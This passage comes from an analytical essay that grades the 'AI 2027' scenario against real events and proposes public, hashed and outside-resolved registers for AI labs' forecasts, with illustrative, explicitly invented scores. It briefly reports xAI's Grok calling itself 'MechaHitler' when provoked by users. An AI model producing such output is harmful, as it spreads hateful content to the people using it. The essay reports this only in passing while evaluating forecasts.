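| The leading model is a good hacker and could help make bioweapons | Hacking help very strong, bioweapons on track |
| Labs train models to follow a written specification | True, but already true at publication |
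| No more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 | Unclear |
| China brings its AI companies together in one national effort by mid-2026 | Apparently wrong |
| The best Chinese models are about six months behind | Basically right |

The "unclear" verdict is about xAI's chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025. A footnote in the scenario had limited the prediction to behaviour that users didn't encourage, and users had provoked some of Grok's behaviour. The footnote is a good example of a resolution criterion written beforehand, which most of the other passages lacked.

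Without criteria, a grader can be too generous. The authors judged bioweapon capabilities on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their risk levels. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog objected that Anthropic had said only that it couldn't rule out the need for stronger safeguards. That precaution is weaker evidence than a test showing that a model could help someone make a weapon.

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reviews the scenario from the outside a year on. FutureSearch is a forecasting company whose staff contributed the most cautious of the forecasts published with the scenario, with a median of 2032 for superhuman coders. By April 2026 the company found many of the parallels with real events unnerving, but it warned that nobody can measure how many details of a story came true or how closely.

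The scenario matched events most closely on hacking. In it, Agent-1 becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code. Anthropic gave a similar explanation for the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of serious software flaws. Anthropic limited access to the model to about 40 organisations. A lab in the scenario also withholds a model, though not until January 2027.

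Another parallel is much looser. In the scenario's May 2027, people with sympathies for AI safety lose their positions or influence. FutureSearch compares this with February 2026, when the US defence secretary designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused some of the Pentagon's terms. The target, the date and the dispute were all different. A less sympathetic grader could call it a miss, since the scenario's leading lab and the government work closely together. (OpenAI's expanded Pentagon contract fits the story better.)

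FutureSearch also pointed out that China, which is central to the scenario, had done little that outsiders could see. FutureSearch moved its median forecast only from 2032 to 2031, because it still expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and friction with government to slow the labs. Because a year had also passed, the expected wait fell from about seven years to five.

### What the scenario committed to

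Even the dates are disputed. *AI 2027* introduces Agent-1 under the heading "Late 2025", but one reader noted that a widely shared graph seemed to put it in 2026. Another read the graph as giving Agent-1 an 80% time horizon between one working week and one month. No model was close to that by the end of 2025, so this reader asked how the authors could count the predictions about Agent-1 as mostly correct.

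Kokotajlo and Lifland did answer some of the other complaints. One reader had expected models to be learning continuously by the end of 2025, and Kokotajlo replied that the scenario put this in early 2027. Lifland agreed that labs had released models sooner after finishing them than the story implied, and said he had forgotten to include this in the grading.

The time horizon has two grades for a similar reason. The graph published with the scenario contained an error and showed a curve that the model behind it didn't produce. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as that curve, but 1.04 times as fast as a central run of the model. The 1.04 figure is a fairer test of the model, but a forecaster who corrects a curve after publication should also be graded on the original, because that is what readers were told.

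OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional company, also makes grading harder. It represents whichever company leads, so the grader can use OpenAI's revenue for 2025 and Anthropic's for 2026. This follows the wording of the forecast, but another reader asked how anyone could grade the size of the leader's lead when different companies were ahead at different things.

How graders describe a delay also affects how serious it looks. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from autumn 2025, judged that the scenario's predictions for August had come true by the end of September, about a month late. But August was about four months after publication, so a one-month delay means that events were moving at about 0.8 times the scenario's pace. At that rate, events that the scenario places 21 months after publication would arrive more than five months late.

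### Self-grading and the harder steps

The authors chose the measures, the weights and the verdicts, so they may have graded themselves generously. Their use of category averages is evidence against this, because it gave a headline figure of 65% when they could have reported 75% or 84%. There is also some separate evidence of skill, as the AI Futures Project reports that staff who shared their names came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in the AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025. Lifland decided how that survey's questions resolved and chose the scoring method, though he kept his own forecasts off the named leaderboard.

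A pace multiplier also has no baseline, so a grade of 65% doesn't show whether the scenario did better than extending the trends of early 2025 would have. The scenario clearly beat the AI Digest survey's respondents on revenue, but both were too optimistic about SWE-Bench.

A more serious objection is that the scenario's early success is weak evidence for its later predictions. A commenter on Second Thoughts described *AI 2027* as two stories, one of fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and another in which AI then suddenly takes over most office work. People who reject the second story could have predicted much of the first. If believers in a sudden takeoff gave the events of 2025 a 70% chance and sceptics gave them 60%, seeing those events multiplies the odds of a takeoff by only 1.17.

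Second Thoughts similarly argued that the two views' predictions hardly differ until AI is far more capable. Lifland replied that useful evidence should appear before then, but that people would have to look for it carefully. The growth of uplift is the best candidate for such evidence, so it matters a lot that uplift is poorly measured.

The scenario may also have been roughly right about capabilities, but partly for the wrong reasons. In February its authors thought, though they were very unsure, that no company had trained a model with substantially more compute than OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used at most a fortieth of the training compute that the scenario gave Agent-1. Better algorithms seem to have produced much of the progress that the scenario attributed to bigger training runs, so its compute forecasts are a poor guide to future progress.

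The time horizon is an early test of the harder steps. The model run that was on schedule at the end of 2025 reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Even if the horizon doubles every four months from METR's three-hour result in the spring, it will reach only about 14 hours by the end of December.

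## How a lab's forecasts could be checked

Kokotajlo and Lifland graded *AI 2027* mostly by rules they chose after publishing it, and readers still disagreed about which year the scenario gave for Agent-1. A lab that wanted people to trust its forecasts could set the grading rules and make its dates clear in advance. No frontier lab seems to do this yet, though several already have some of what they would need.

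### How lab forecasts differ from outside ones

Labs can base forecasts on private information. OpenAI, for example, predicted GPT-4's loss from small models that nobody else could examine. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public evidence on 62 AI systems and found no estimate of training compute for 19 of the 27 closed systems (those whose developers keep the model private). Only seven of the 62 had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon, so outsiders have very little data for relating the two.

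A lab's inside information should make its forecasts more accurate. Outsiders should answer the same questions on the same day, so that their accuracy can be compared with the lab's. The lab's advantage may be small, since Sarma and colleagues observe that people in the same organisation, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines. Some outsiders also have inside information. METR has seen Anthropic's internal data, and lab employees sit on the LEAP panel, so each forecaster should declare what confidential material they have seen.

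Labs also have financial and political reasons to prefer some forecasts to others. Anthropic cited fast progress to the White House as a reason for policy and presented it to investors as a business plan. A proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities, but a poor Brier score would harm a lab much less than a failed funding round. An outside auditor should therefore also check that the published forecast is the one the lab uses for planning, and report any difference.

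Outside forecasters and the people who run their questions have interests too. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, the benchmark behind questions in both the AI Digest survey and LEAP, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Sarma and colleagues report that the mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* disputes a summary of LEAP's results on when AI will forecast better than superforecasters. The objection may be sound, but Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and would lose business if AI beat them. Outsiders should declare their funding and employers for the same reason labs should.

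A lab can influence some of the outcomes it forecasts. OpenAI, for example, could move staff and chips onto its research intern to meet its target date. Outsiders should know about such a target before they make their own forecasts, so that the lab gets credit only for what it knew beyond its own plans. The lab should also forecast things it can't control, such as a rival's results. Most outsiders have little influence over outcomes, but Cotra forecasts METR's time-horizon results and works at METR, which chooses the tasks and decides when to publish. People who produce a measurement can still forecast it, but whoever scores the forecasts should report theirs separately.

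Finally, labs control many of the definitions and much of the data. OpenAI seems to have defined its intern only when it announced success, and Anthropic had Claude rate how much research Claude leads. The AI Futures Project, though not a lab, had similar freedom when it chose the measures for grading its own scenario. The remedy is to write the criteria in advance and let an outsider with access to the data judge whether they were met.

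### What to register

A register is a public, dated list of forecasts that nobody can alter afterwards. Each entry should contain the question, a probability or a few quantiles, the deadline, the criteria, the data source and the name of the outside resolver (the person or organisation that will judge the outcome).

Jack Clark made one of the forecasts that come closest to being ready to score. In May, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he put the chance that some AI model would "fully" train its own successor before 2029 at "60%+". The forecast has a deadline, but it gives a range instead of a single probability, and the Brier score depends on which value in that range is used. At 60%, the score would be 0.16 if the event happened and 0.36 if it didn't. At 95%, which "60%+" also allows, the scores would be 0.0025 and 0.90.

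To register the forecast, Clark would have to choose one number and say whether it was a personal view or Anthropic's. The entry would also have to define "fully". For example, it would have to specify whether a model still counts as having trained its successor if a person approves the budget, or stops the training run once to fix a broken machine. It would also have to specify whether the successor must be better than the model that trained it.

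Questions about benchmarks need even more detail. Costa points out that a score depends on the version of the test, the prompts and software around the model, the computing power it may use and the grading method. The model tested can also differ from the one people expect. Sarma and colleagues recount that Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 Maverick for conversation and submitted it to a public leaderboard, though it differed substantially from the version Meta released.

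METR's change from one version of its time-horizon test to the next shows how much this matters. Costa compared seven models measured on both versions and found that each doubling on the old one corresponded to 2^1.206, or about 2.3 times, on the new one. A fourfold increase on the old test would therefore be about 5.3-fold on the new one. A forecaster who had correctly predicted fourfold growth would look too cautious because METR had improved its test. (With only seven models, the 95% confidence interval runs from 4.1-fold to 6.9-fold.)

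The test may also stop being useful before the deadline. Anthropic reports that AI scores on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research, rose from about 20% to near the maximum in fifteen months. METR's older tasks can't measure horizons much beyond 16 hours. An entry should therefore name a second measure in advance, or state that the resolver will cancel the question if the first measure fails.

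The resolver should get the same fee whatever the answer is. A lab may need to remove confidential details from the resolver's explanation, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment, but it shouldn't be able to remove the answer itself.

The register also needs to be hosted somewhere that will last. RAND has shut down its public forecasting programme, which began at Georgetown University and moved to the University of Maryland before reaching RAND. A read-only archive preserves the questions and the forecasters' accuracy rankings. An organisation that hosts a forecast for 2035 could easily close before then, so several institutions should keep copies.

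### Sealed forecasts

Some forecasts, such as the score a lab expects from a model it hasn't announced, would reveal the lab's plans. The lab can keep such a forecast secret and still prove later what it predicted by publishing a "hash" of it. A hash is a short string of characters that a public formula can produce from any text. The same text always gives the same string, but changing a single digit gives a completely different one. There is no practical way to recover the text from the string, or to find another text with the same string.

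*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a contest for AI forecasters in which each contestant adds a long random number, called a salt, to its probabilities and publishes the hash of the whole text. After the deadline, the contestant reveals the probabilities and the salt. The contest's software then computes the hash again and checks that it matches the published one.

Without a salt, a rival who knew a forecast's wording could hash it with each of the 101 whole percentages from 0% to 100% and see which hash matched. The contest's salts are 32 bytes long, so there are about 10^77 possible salts for each percentage.

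A lab could publish the hash in the register with a general description of the subject, a deadline and a date for releasing the text. The resolver would hold a copy of the text and the salt, in case the lab later claimed to have lost them. If OpenAI had published a hash of its predictions for GPT-4's coding performance before training ended, anyone could have confirmed in March 2023 that the predictions came before the results.

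A hash proves only that the text existed by a certain date. A lab could seal ten different forecasts for the same event, from 5% to 95%, and later reveal only the best one. The register should therefore allow each forecaster one current forecast per question and give the worst possible score to any that the forecaster doesn't reveal on time. A lab could also run a test privately and then submit the result as a forecast. A hash can't prevent this, so the resolver would need to see the lab's internal records.

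### Comparisons, dates and the yearly report

Every question should have a baseline forecast, published along with the lab's. Epoch AI's capability index began rising faster in 2024, so it would often be better to have two baselines, one fitted to the whole series and one to the past year.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov subtract a forecaster's Brier score from the baseline's. If the baseline gives an event a 60% chance, the forecaster gives it 80%, and the event happens, the forecaster's lead is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. Forecasters can't change the baseline's score, so they still do best by reporting what they believe. That isn't always true with the skill ratio.

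Outside forecasters should answer each question twice, once before they see the lab's forecast and once after. Once the outcomes are known, comparing their first answers with the lab's shows whether the lab is more accurate than they are. Comparing their first and second answers shows whether seeing the lab's forecasts made theirs more accurate, which can happen even if the lab is overconfident. For instance, if the outsiders move from 30% to 45% after seeing the lab's 80%, and the event happens, the lab's forecast has improved theirs.

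AI forecasters could also answer every question, at little cost. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of tests by Metaculus and others, puts them close to the accuracy of Metaculus users as a group but behind professional forecasters. At least one AI forecaster should run on another company's model, so that the lab's forecasts aren't compared only with those from its own product.

The evaluator should score forecasts on fixed dates, such as the end of each June and December, and wait until a question's deadline to score it, even if the answer is already known. Otherwise, forecasters who predicted milestones that were reached early would look more accurate than they are.

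The yearly report should cover every forecast, including any the lab has withdrawn. Suppose a lab gives each of 20 events a 70% chance and 14 happen. It is perfectly calibrated, with an average Brier score of 0.21. If it withdrew its forecasts for four of the six events that didn't happen shortly before the deadline, its score would improve to 0.14. A withdrawn forecast should therefore keep its last probability and be scored like any other. If the resolver cancels a question, for example because a benchmark's owner took it offline, the report should still list the question and give the reason.

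The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, already grades its own predictions. By July 2026 it had graded 59 from its 2018 to 2024 editions as 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses, a hit rate of 53%, or 59% if partial hits count as half. Publishing the misses is admirable, but the predictions had no probabilities attached, so readers can't tell whether 53% is good or bad. Partial verdicts also depend heavily on the grader's judgment. Of ten predictions from the 2025 edition, two were hits and five were partial hits, so the hit rate is 20% if partial hits are excluded and 45% if they count as half.

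### RAND's proposals and what labs already do

Sarma and colleagues propose frequent forecasting tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with a record of each forecaster's accuracy. They cite a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015, in which some people and methods did much better than simple baselines. They also want standard question formats, so that a change of wording isn't mistaken for a change of opinion, and independent teams that try to reproduce influential forecasting models and find where they fail.

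The tournaments would be a clear improvement. The next step, giving the most accurate forecasters more weight on long-run questions, is harder to justify. Sarma and colleagues call this an open problem, and so far people's short-run accuracy on AI has had almost no relation to their views about the long run.

The review mostly recommends that labs share data rather than forecasts. Labs would measure how much of their research AI performs, using standard formats so that they could share the results securely with regulators or trusted evaluators. The review also notes that a lab might not go first, because being the only one to share such figures could help its competitors or attract regulators. An agreement among labs, or one that a government arranges, would reduce that problem. A register would have the same difficulty, because the first lab to publish its record would be the only one whose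 mistakes were public.

Labs have made some progress on measurement. In September, OpenAI called for a requirement that it and other companies publicly track their progress towards AI that improves itself, and said it would keep publishing such information with or without one. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems and data comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. Those evaluators would also be well placed to judge whether forecasts came true.

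None of this commits a lab to a prediction. When Anthropic announced its forecasting work in March, it promised the Institute would report candidly on what it learned. Its research agenda in May didn't mention a register, scores or outside resolvers, but it did say the Institute's work would increasingly inform Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company focused on humanity's long-term interests. It would make sense to give the Trust sealed forecasts, because it could act on them before the public saw them.

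### Four questions for March 2028

OpenAI's goal of an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028 is a good candidate for a register, because there is still time to define it. OpenAI now describes this as a system that can advance deep learning and alignment under human supervision. That could mean several things, so it is better to ask several questions, all about the strongest system OpenAI's researchers are using on 31 March 2028.

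| Subject | Criterion for "yes" | Outside resolver |
|---|---|---|
| Long tasks | Without help, it completes at least half of 40 new research tasks that take skilled people two to four weeks | A testing organisation such as METR |
| Open questions | It answers the central questions of ten unpublished papers, and at least three answers earn a "weak accept" or better | Conference reviewers |
| Research choices | AI leads at least half of a random sample of tasks that involve choosing research topics or designing experiments | Evaluators with access to OpenAI's records |
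| Speed | Teams with the system finish projects in at most half the time that teams without it take | Academics who run a randomised trial |

The question about open research would be answered by repeating the study by Kirgis and colleagues, in which an agent's two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers in that study knew an AI had done the work. In the repeat, reviewers should get a mix of human and AI papers without being told which is which.

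The question about research choices is about the work that distinguishes a researcher from an intern. In August 2026, OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its coding agents wrote. Evaluators could use the scale from Anthropic's automation index to decide whether AI "leads" a task. IT之家 reports that Anthropic divided its research into 378 detailed kinds of task. OpenAI's evaluators should finalize a similar list before sampling, so that the company can't improve its result by relabelling work.

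Measuring how much the system speeds up work requires a trial because people judge their own productivity badly. Sarma and colleagues cite METR's 2025 trial, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. OpenAI could randomly assign 100 short projects to be done with or without the system. This would slow some of its work, and a lab may resist that more than any other part of the procedure.

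Figures OpenAI has already published can provide a baseline for the long tasks. Agents' success rate without human help on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October, a gain of 0.18 a month in log-odds. If that gain continues for 17 months, and each doubling in task length subtracts 0.46, the success rate on three-week tasks would be 63% in March 2028. Using the slower improvement on two-to-four-hour tasks (from 23% to 46%) gives 49%. The threshold is 50%, so a baseline probability of 55% seems fair. It is rough because it assumes that tasks 20 times longer follow the same pattern, and that the resolver's tasks are like the ones OpenAI's researchers choose to delegate. The other three questions have no published series to extend, so their baseline is 50%.

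The forecasts and outcomes in the next table are invented. The scores are Brier scores, so lower is better.

| Question | Outcome | OpenAI | Score | Outsiders | Score | Baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long tasks | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 65% | 0.12 | 55% | 0.20 |
| Open questions | No | 60% | 0.36 | 30% | 0.09 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Research choices | No | 50% | 0.25 | 20% | 0.04 | 50% | 0.25 |
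| Speed | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 50% | 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Average | | | 0.19 | | 0.13 | | 0.24 |

In this example, OpenAI's forecasts score better than the baseline but worse than the outsiders' forecasts. OpenAI was right to be confident about long tasks and speed, but too confident about the parts of research that need judgement.

The resolvers should also run the tests on 31 March and 30 September 2027, with new tasks each time so that OpenAI can't train on the old ones. Suppose that on the long-task question OpenAI gives 15% for March 2027, 45% for September 2027 and 80% for March 2028, and the outsiders give 5%, 25% and 65%. If the system first passes in September 2027 and passes again in March 2028, OpenAI's average score is 0.12 and the outsiders' is 0.23. With the added test dates, OpenAI gets credit for expecting the advance sooner.

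OpenAI should also state now which of the four results would count as reaching its goal. If it requires all four, it should register a probability that all four happen. That probability can't be higher than 50%, because the table shows that OpenAI gives the result about research choices only a 50% chance.

### Rivals and lawsuits

Labs may object that forecasts would reveal their plans to competitors, but sealing the forecasts mostly solves this. By the time a forecast becomes public, perhaps two years later, competitors will usually have learned as much from the released model. Even the description of a sealed forecast can reveal some of the lab's plans, so the lab may have to keep it as general as "a capability of our next model". If the text must stay secret for longer, the resolver can publish only the score.

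But a sealed forecast doesn't warn anyone. If a lab thinks there is a 40% chance that its next model will be able to carry out serious cyberattacks, governments and software companies need to know before the model exists. Labs should therefore publish their forecasts of dangerous capabilities, and seal only the technical details behind them. Publishing these forecasts will sometimes help a rival, and the procedure can't prevent that.

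A forecast register would still carry legal risk. Anyone suing the company could use it as a convenient list of failed predictions, and a court could order the company to produce even sealed forecasts. A sincere forecast would be easier to defend, but company lawyers may still prefer to publish nothing. Lawmakers could change this by giving more legal protection to forecasts in a register that meets certain standards.

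### Forecasts that change the outcome

A warning can prevent the event it predicts. If a lab forecasts a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks and software companies respond by fixing their systems, the forecast may look wrong because it was useful. A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. Gordon Moore, who first observed that the number of components on a chip doubled at regular intervals, later called the trend "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Chipmakers had adopted it as their schedule because they expected their competitors to keep to it. Sarma and colleagues argue that optimistic AI forecasts can similarly speed up progress by attracting money and talent.

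Labs can partly solve this problem by forecasting the capability as well as the harm. In August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities and restricted the model to more secure research environments. Those restrictions could have prevented the cyberattacks that a forecast predicted, but a forecast of Astra's score on a hacking test could still have been checked.

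A lab could also make conditional forecasts, which Sarma and colleagues recommend because they are more useful to decision-makers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *About FRI* lists them among its methods for comparing policies. A lab might give a major attack a 40% chance if nothing changes and a 10% chance if software companies adopt certain defences. If they adopt the defences and no attack follows, the 10% forecast gets a score of 0.01, but the 40% forecast gets no score because nobody can find out what would have happened without the defences.

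An evaluator could check whether each kind of conditional forecast was well calibrated over many questions. But this wouldn't show how much the defences had helped, because companies are more likely to adopt them when the danger is greatest. This check therefore can't fully distinguish a successful warning from a false alarm.

Conditional forecasts work better for planned changes in the pace of research. Anthropic says it would expect its published measures of AI development to shift if labs coordinated to slow down. A lab could register one forecast that assumes such an agreement and another that assumes none, and the resolver would score whichever applied. For forecasts that could be self-fulfilling, the lab should also predict its own spending on compute. If progress matches the forecast only because the lab spent three times as much as it expected, the match is weaker evidence of foresight.

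### Too few outcomes

The most serious objection is that a few years of AI forecasts can't show who is best. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that it takes about 350 resolved yes-or-no questions to detect an average lead of 0.02 in Brier score over a market's forecasts with 80% reliability. Detecting a lead of 0.01 takes roughly four times as many. A lab that resolved 20 questions a year would need more than 17 years to reach 350. The State of AI Report graded 59 predictions over seven editions, and at that rate would need about 40 editions.

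AI questions are also correlated, so even 350 of them would provide less information than that calculation assumes. Resolving many questions from the same source makes this worse. In Costa's audit, 52 of the 71 quantitative results came from METR's time-horizon work, so a flaw in METR's tasks could affect most of them.

The invented scores for 2028 have the same weakness, because a different outcome on one question would have reversed the ranking. The outsiders beat OpenAI by 0.06, but OpenAI would have won by 0.09 if the AI's papers had met the threshold.

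Shorter deadlines would help, and so would having several labs answer different questions in the same format. If five labs each resolved 20 questions a year, an evaluator could start to compare the labs as a group with outsiders after a few years. The procedure still couldn't reliably rank individual labs before the end of the decade.

Even a short record of forecasts can reveal serious overconfidence. Suppose a lab gives a 90% chance to each of ten largely unrelated events, and only five happen. A well-calibrated forecaster would do that badly in about one of every 600 sets of ten forecasts. Overconfidence this large could therefore become clear within a year or two, but it would take much longer to tell a good forecaster from a slightly better one.
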